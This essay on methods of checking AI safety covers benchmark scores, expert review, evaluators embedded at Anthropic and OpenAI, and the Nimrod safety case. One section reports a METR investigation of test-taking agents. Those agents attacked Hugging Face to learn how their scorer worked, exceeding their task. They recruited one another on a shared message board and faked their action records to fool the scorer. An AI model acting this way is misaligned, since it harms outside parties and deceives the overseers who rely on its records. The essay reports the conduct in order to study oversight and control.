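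Holding companies to arguments instead of fixed rules may also free staff for more useful work. Explaining Anthropic's change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the policy's lead authors felt that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts", a complaint critics also make about scores. Zvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

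### What METR learned about the agents' motives

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking skill. The test's pass rate measures how many tasks they completed, so an agent that gave up on a task lowers it by the same amount as one that attacked another company and never submitted an answer. Someone has to read what the agents did and why to tell these cases apart.

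METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to do this with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based mainly on a message board where about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

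The trouble started mostly with agents whose tasks were impossible because the test's designers had accidentally included software flaws that nobody could exploit. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They expected the scoring program to check their methods, so they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, not to steal answers.

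The agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought the information would help the group and were inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board, more than 90% quickly took part. Some ran experiments that might help others at the risk of failing their own tasks, occasionally under pressure from agents that acted as recruiters.

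At least a fifth of the agents aimed to tamper with the records of their actions. About 7% faked some entries, though every fake the investigators found was a small test. In the cases they saw, the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

These motives point to different fixes. Removing impossible tasks, stopping agents from contacting one another and keeping records that they can't alter address what Wijk and colleagues found. If the agents had mainly wanted the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on hiding them better. The inquiry also found that an agent had refused to join the attack, which deserves credit but doesn't count towards the pass rate. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it.

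The findings have large gaps. The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse. Wijk and colleagues couldn't question the main model involved. They had so much material that they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. One automated search for faked records missed the ones made by the agent that had founded the message board.

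The findings also depended on how much time the investigators had. OpenAI first allowed two days on its premises, then invited the team back twice, for six days in total. The investigators learned only on the third visit that a recurring word in the messages was an agent's name, not a phase of a project as they had thought. Looser criteria also changed the estimate of how many agents wanted to tamper with records, giving about 50% instead of 20%. Reading transcripts therefore doesn't remove measurement problems, but Wijk and colleagues could describe theirs alongside the results.

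According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR considers a full investigation a much bigger job that would take weeks or months. Investigators would trace the misbehaviour to specific training runs and check whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Investigators who arrive after an incident see only what the company has kept. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company all the time, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The table shows the main arrangements that followed.

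| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
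| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers a single training run for now |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has come closest to keeping its promise in its agreement with METR. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted text. The other evaluators at Anthropic have less access and weaker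 rights to publish.

OpenAI has delivered much less than Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of organisations but notes that the projects are short pilots and that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. A model's transcripts can't replace those conversations, because employees often know which problems a company has chosen not to write down.

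OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors may ask to interview people not on the approved list. It does provide material that outsiders almost never see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and versions of models saved during training.

Some people who know OpenAI well are unconvinced by Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak was the company's technical contact for two of the investigators in the Hugging Face case, and is one of three safety researchers it later fired. He called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The evaluators had barely started when he wrote this, so their reports will be a better test of whether narrow access produces useful findings.

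### How far experts agree

Even with complete access, experts may reach different conclusions. The AI Safety Index hides such differences by publishing only the average of its reviewers' grades. Suppose six reviewers grade a company's safety framework. If all six give it a C+, the average is 2.3. If three give it an A- and three a D, the average is 2.35, which is also a C+. The first C+ is much more trustworthy, because in the second case half the panel thinks the framework is good and the other half thinks it is nearly worthless.

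The choice of reviewers could also affect small differences between companies. If individual grades typically differ from the average by a full letter, the mean of seven has a typical error of about 0.38 points, more than the 0.3 that separates a C from a C+. Fewer reviewers per domain would make the error larger, though a reviewer who grades every company harshly affects the ranking less. The Future of Life Institute could show how much reviewers disagreed, without naming them, by printing the highest and lowest grade beside each average.

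NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, has measured this kind of disagreement. In 2021 its organisers sent 882 of the submitted papers to two separate committees, and the committees reached different decisions on about 23% of them. A smaller experiment at the 2014 conference found disagreement on about 26% of papers.

The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and each accepted slightly less than a quarter. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%, so expert review removed only about a third of the disagreement expected by chance. Each committee would have rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

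Reviewing safety is easier than reviewing conference papers in some ways and harder in others. NeurIPS accepts a limited number of papers, and many submissions fall near the borderline, where a small difference of opinion changes the decision. A safety reviewer can ask the company for more evidence and doesn't have to reject a fixed share of systems. But safety reviewers have to judge events that haven't happened yet, while a paper contains nearly everything its reviewers need. The NeurIPS experiment gives a good reason to use several reviewers and publish their disagreements, especially when a decision is close.

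### The Nimrod safety case

Experts can also agree and be wrong. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the Ministry of Defence's safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found the safety case full of errors and concluded that a careful one would have revealed the danger of fire and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people who prepared the original had mostly assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly.

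The same thing could easily happen in AI. A company that has already announced a launch date wants its safety case to succeed, and its staff may look for evidence that supports the claim rather than evidence against it. A long document can make this harder to notice. The Nimrod case also weakens the usual answer that an independent adviser will catch such mistakes, since QinetiQ had that role and missed them.

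Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", to remind the people writing them that their job is to look for danger. He also wanted the people who operate a system to write more of the case themselves, and he wanted cases to be shorter and easier to understand. By that standard, a 186-page Risk Report is worryingly long, although a shorter one could more easily leave out an eleven-month gap in a safeguard.

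### Cost and capture

Careful examination is expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript, not counting people's time. Most developers release several models a year, and few outside experts have the skills to examine them. One organisation, METR, has investigated OpenAI's breach, reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, placed staff inside Anthropic and agreed to assess OpenAI's largest training run. If METR consistently missed some kind of problem, that could affect what the public learns about both companies.

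Capture is a more serious problem. It happens when examiners come to serve the interests of the company they examine, whether or not they mean to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that OpenAI often approves individual members of the research teams and sets different terms for each organisation. An evaluator that upsets the company may wait longer the next time it requests access.

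Wijk and colleagues are unusually frank about this pressure. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted the computing credits, and OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public. The investigators admit they considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their decisions on wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

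Money can tie an evaluator more closely to the laboratory it assesses. Anthropic is paying for an evaluation by Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Accenture already has a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has publicly opposed such arrangements and wants embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

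Redactions limit what readers can check even when the evaluator is independent. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details could help competitors go faster. Readers have to trust METR on the redacted points much as they would have trusted Anthropic before, though METR doesn't sell AI models.

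### Dissent and claims that can fail

The best protection against a captured reviewer is a right to disagree in public, which METR has already used. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR could find the argument inadequate without believing that the risk was high, a distinction that a benchmark score can't convey.

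Reviewers can also change the argument before the public relies on it. METR (2026) published its original review of the section, an updated review and an explanation of what had changed, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. METR was less critical in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which found the evidence on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 mostly clear, with some places where more analysis would help. METR's reviews are more informative because it sometimes approves and sometimes objects.

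Anthropic has given up some control over who reviews it. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes. The trust is supposed to keep the company to its public mission, but it is still part of the company's structure. One critic of the Hugging Face inquiry wants investigators as independent as the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and laws that would force companies to cooperate after sufficiently serious incidents.

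Stating claims in advance makes it harder for a company to adjust its argument to fit the results. Apollo Research and OpenAI have published four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

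The claim about use by staff is the easiest to refute, because one confirmed attempt would be enough. The claim about strong tests is harder to settle, since OpenAI could respond to a bad result by questioning the test, and Apollo could get a good result with tests that were too weak. The two organisations would have to agree beforehand on what makes a test strong. Apollo's terms also restrict what it can publish. It cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so.

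### Scores, profiles and judgement compared

The table compares expert judgement with a summary score and a profile. The AI Safety Index belongs partly in both the expert judgement and summary score columns, because it averages human judgements.

| | Summary score | Profile | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for each extra model, since computers run and mark most of the tests | About the same, plus the work of setting any minimums | High, with weeks of skilled work for a thorough examination |
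| Comparability | Gives a clear ranking, though the weights may decide it | Good for each risk, but there may be no overall winner | Poor, because examiners, questions and access differ |
| Ease of gaming | High if developers can train for the tests or improve only the cheapest parts | Similar for each test, but a strong result can't cover up a weak one | Hard to prepare for in full, but companies can restrict access or choose friendly examiners |
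| Coverage of unmeasured risks | None | None, though the publisher can list the gaps | Potentially wide, but only where examiners think to look |

Comparability is the hardest of these qualities to add to expert judgement. Readers can't fairly rank two companies from a report on four months inside one and a report on six weeks inside the other. Publishers could instead grade how thorough each examination was. AVERI, an auditing institute founded by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has defined four "AI Assurance Levels" for this kind of work, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Buyers could then see which company had a deep audit and which had a brief one, without mistaking either label for a measure of safety.

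### Dividing the work

A mixed system would use automated tests for failures that are common and easy to define, such as giving a plain answer to a dangerous request. Every developer would run the tests on every new version and publish a profile of scores, with a minimum score for each risk. The tests are cheap enough to repeat often, and they would let small developers show basic competence without paying for months of outside review.

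Numbers could also be used to decide when a developer owes the public a fuller argument. OpenAI's November proposal would set common thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to show that it could still monitor the model reliably. Companies would need to measure perplexity on the same text in the same way, or each could choose text that kept its model from crossing the threshold. Experts would then decide whether the developer's argument was good enough.

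Suppose independent reviewers can examine ten of the 100 models that companies release in a year. They might choose eight because of high capability, unusual test results or warnings from staff, and draw two at random from the rest. Without the random draw, a company could learn which results lead to a review and keep its models' results just below that level.

For each chosen model, the developer would write a safety case for its main uses and state what evidence would make it withdraw the case. At least two reviewers would judge the case independently, then discuss it and publish any remaining disagreement. Evaluators inside the company would check whether staff followed the documented safeguards. They could also examine security and safety culture, which outside tests can't assess.

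Investigators would take over after a serious incident, and their findings would be used to build new tests. OpenAI has already done a version of this itself. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff saw while using a model built for long tasks, and that tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access and restored limited use only after it had built new tests from the failures and added monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions. Each new test frees experts to look for problems that nobody has described yet.

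The system would also need a rule for cases in which tests and experts disagree, as they did over OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Suppose either can block a release. If tests catch 60% of serious faults, experts catch 50%, and the two make their mistakes independently, 20% of faults get past both. But if tests wrongly block 5% of safe models and experts wrongly block 10%, the company delays about 14.5% of its safe releases. In practice the benefit of using both would be smaller, because a fault that the model hides well, or that nobody has thought of, would probably get past both.
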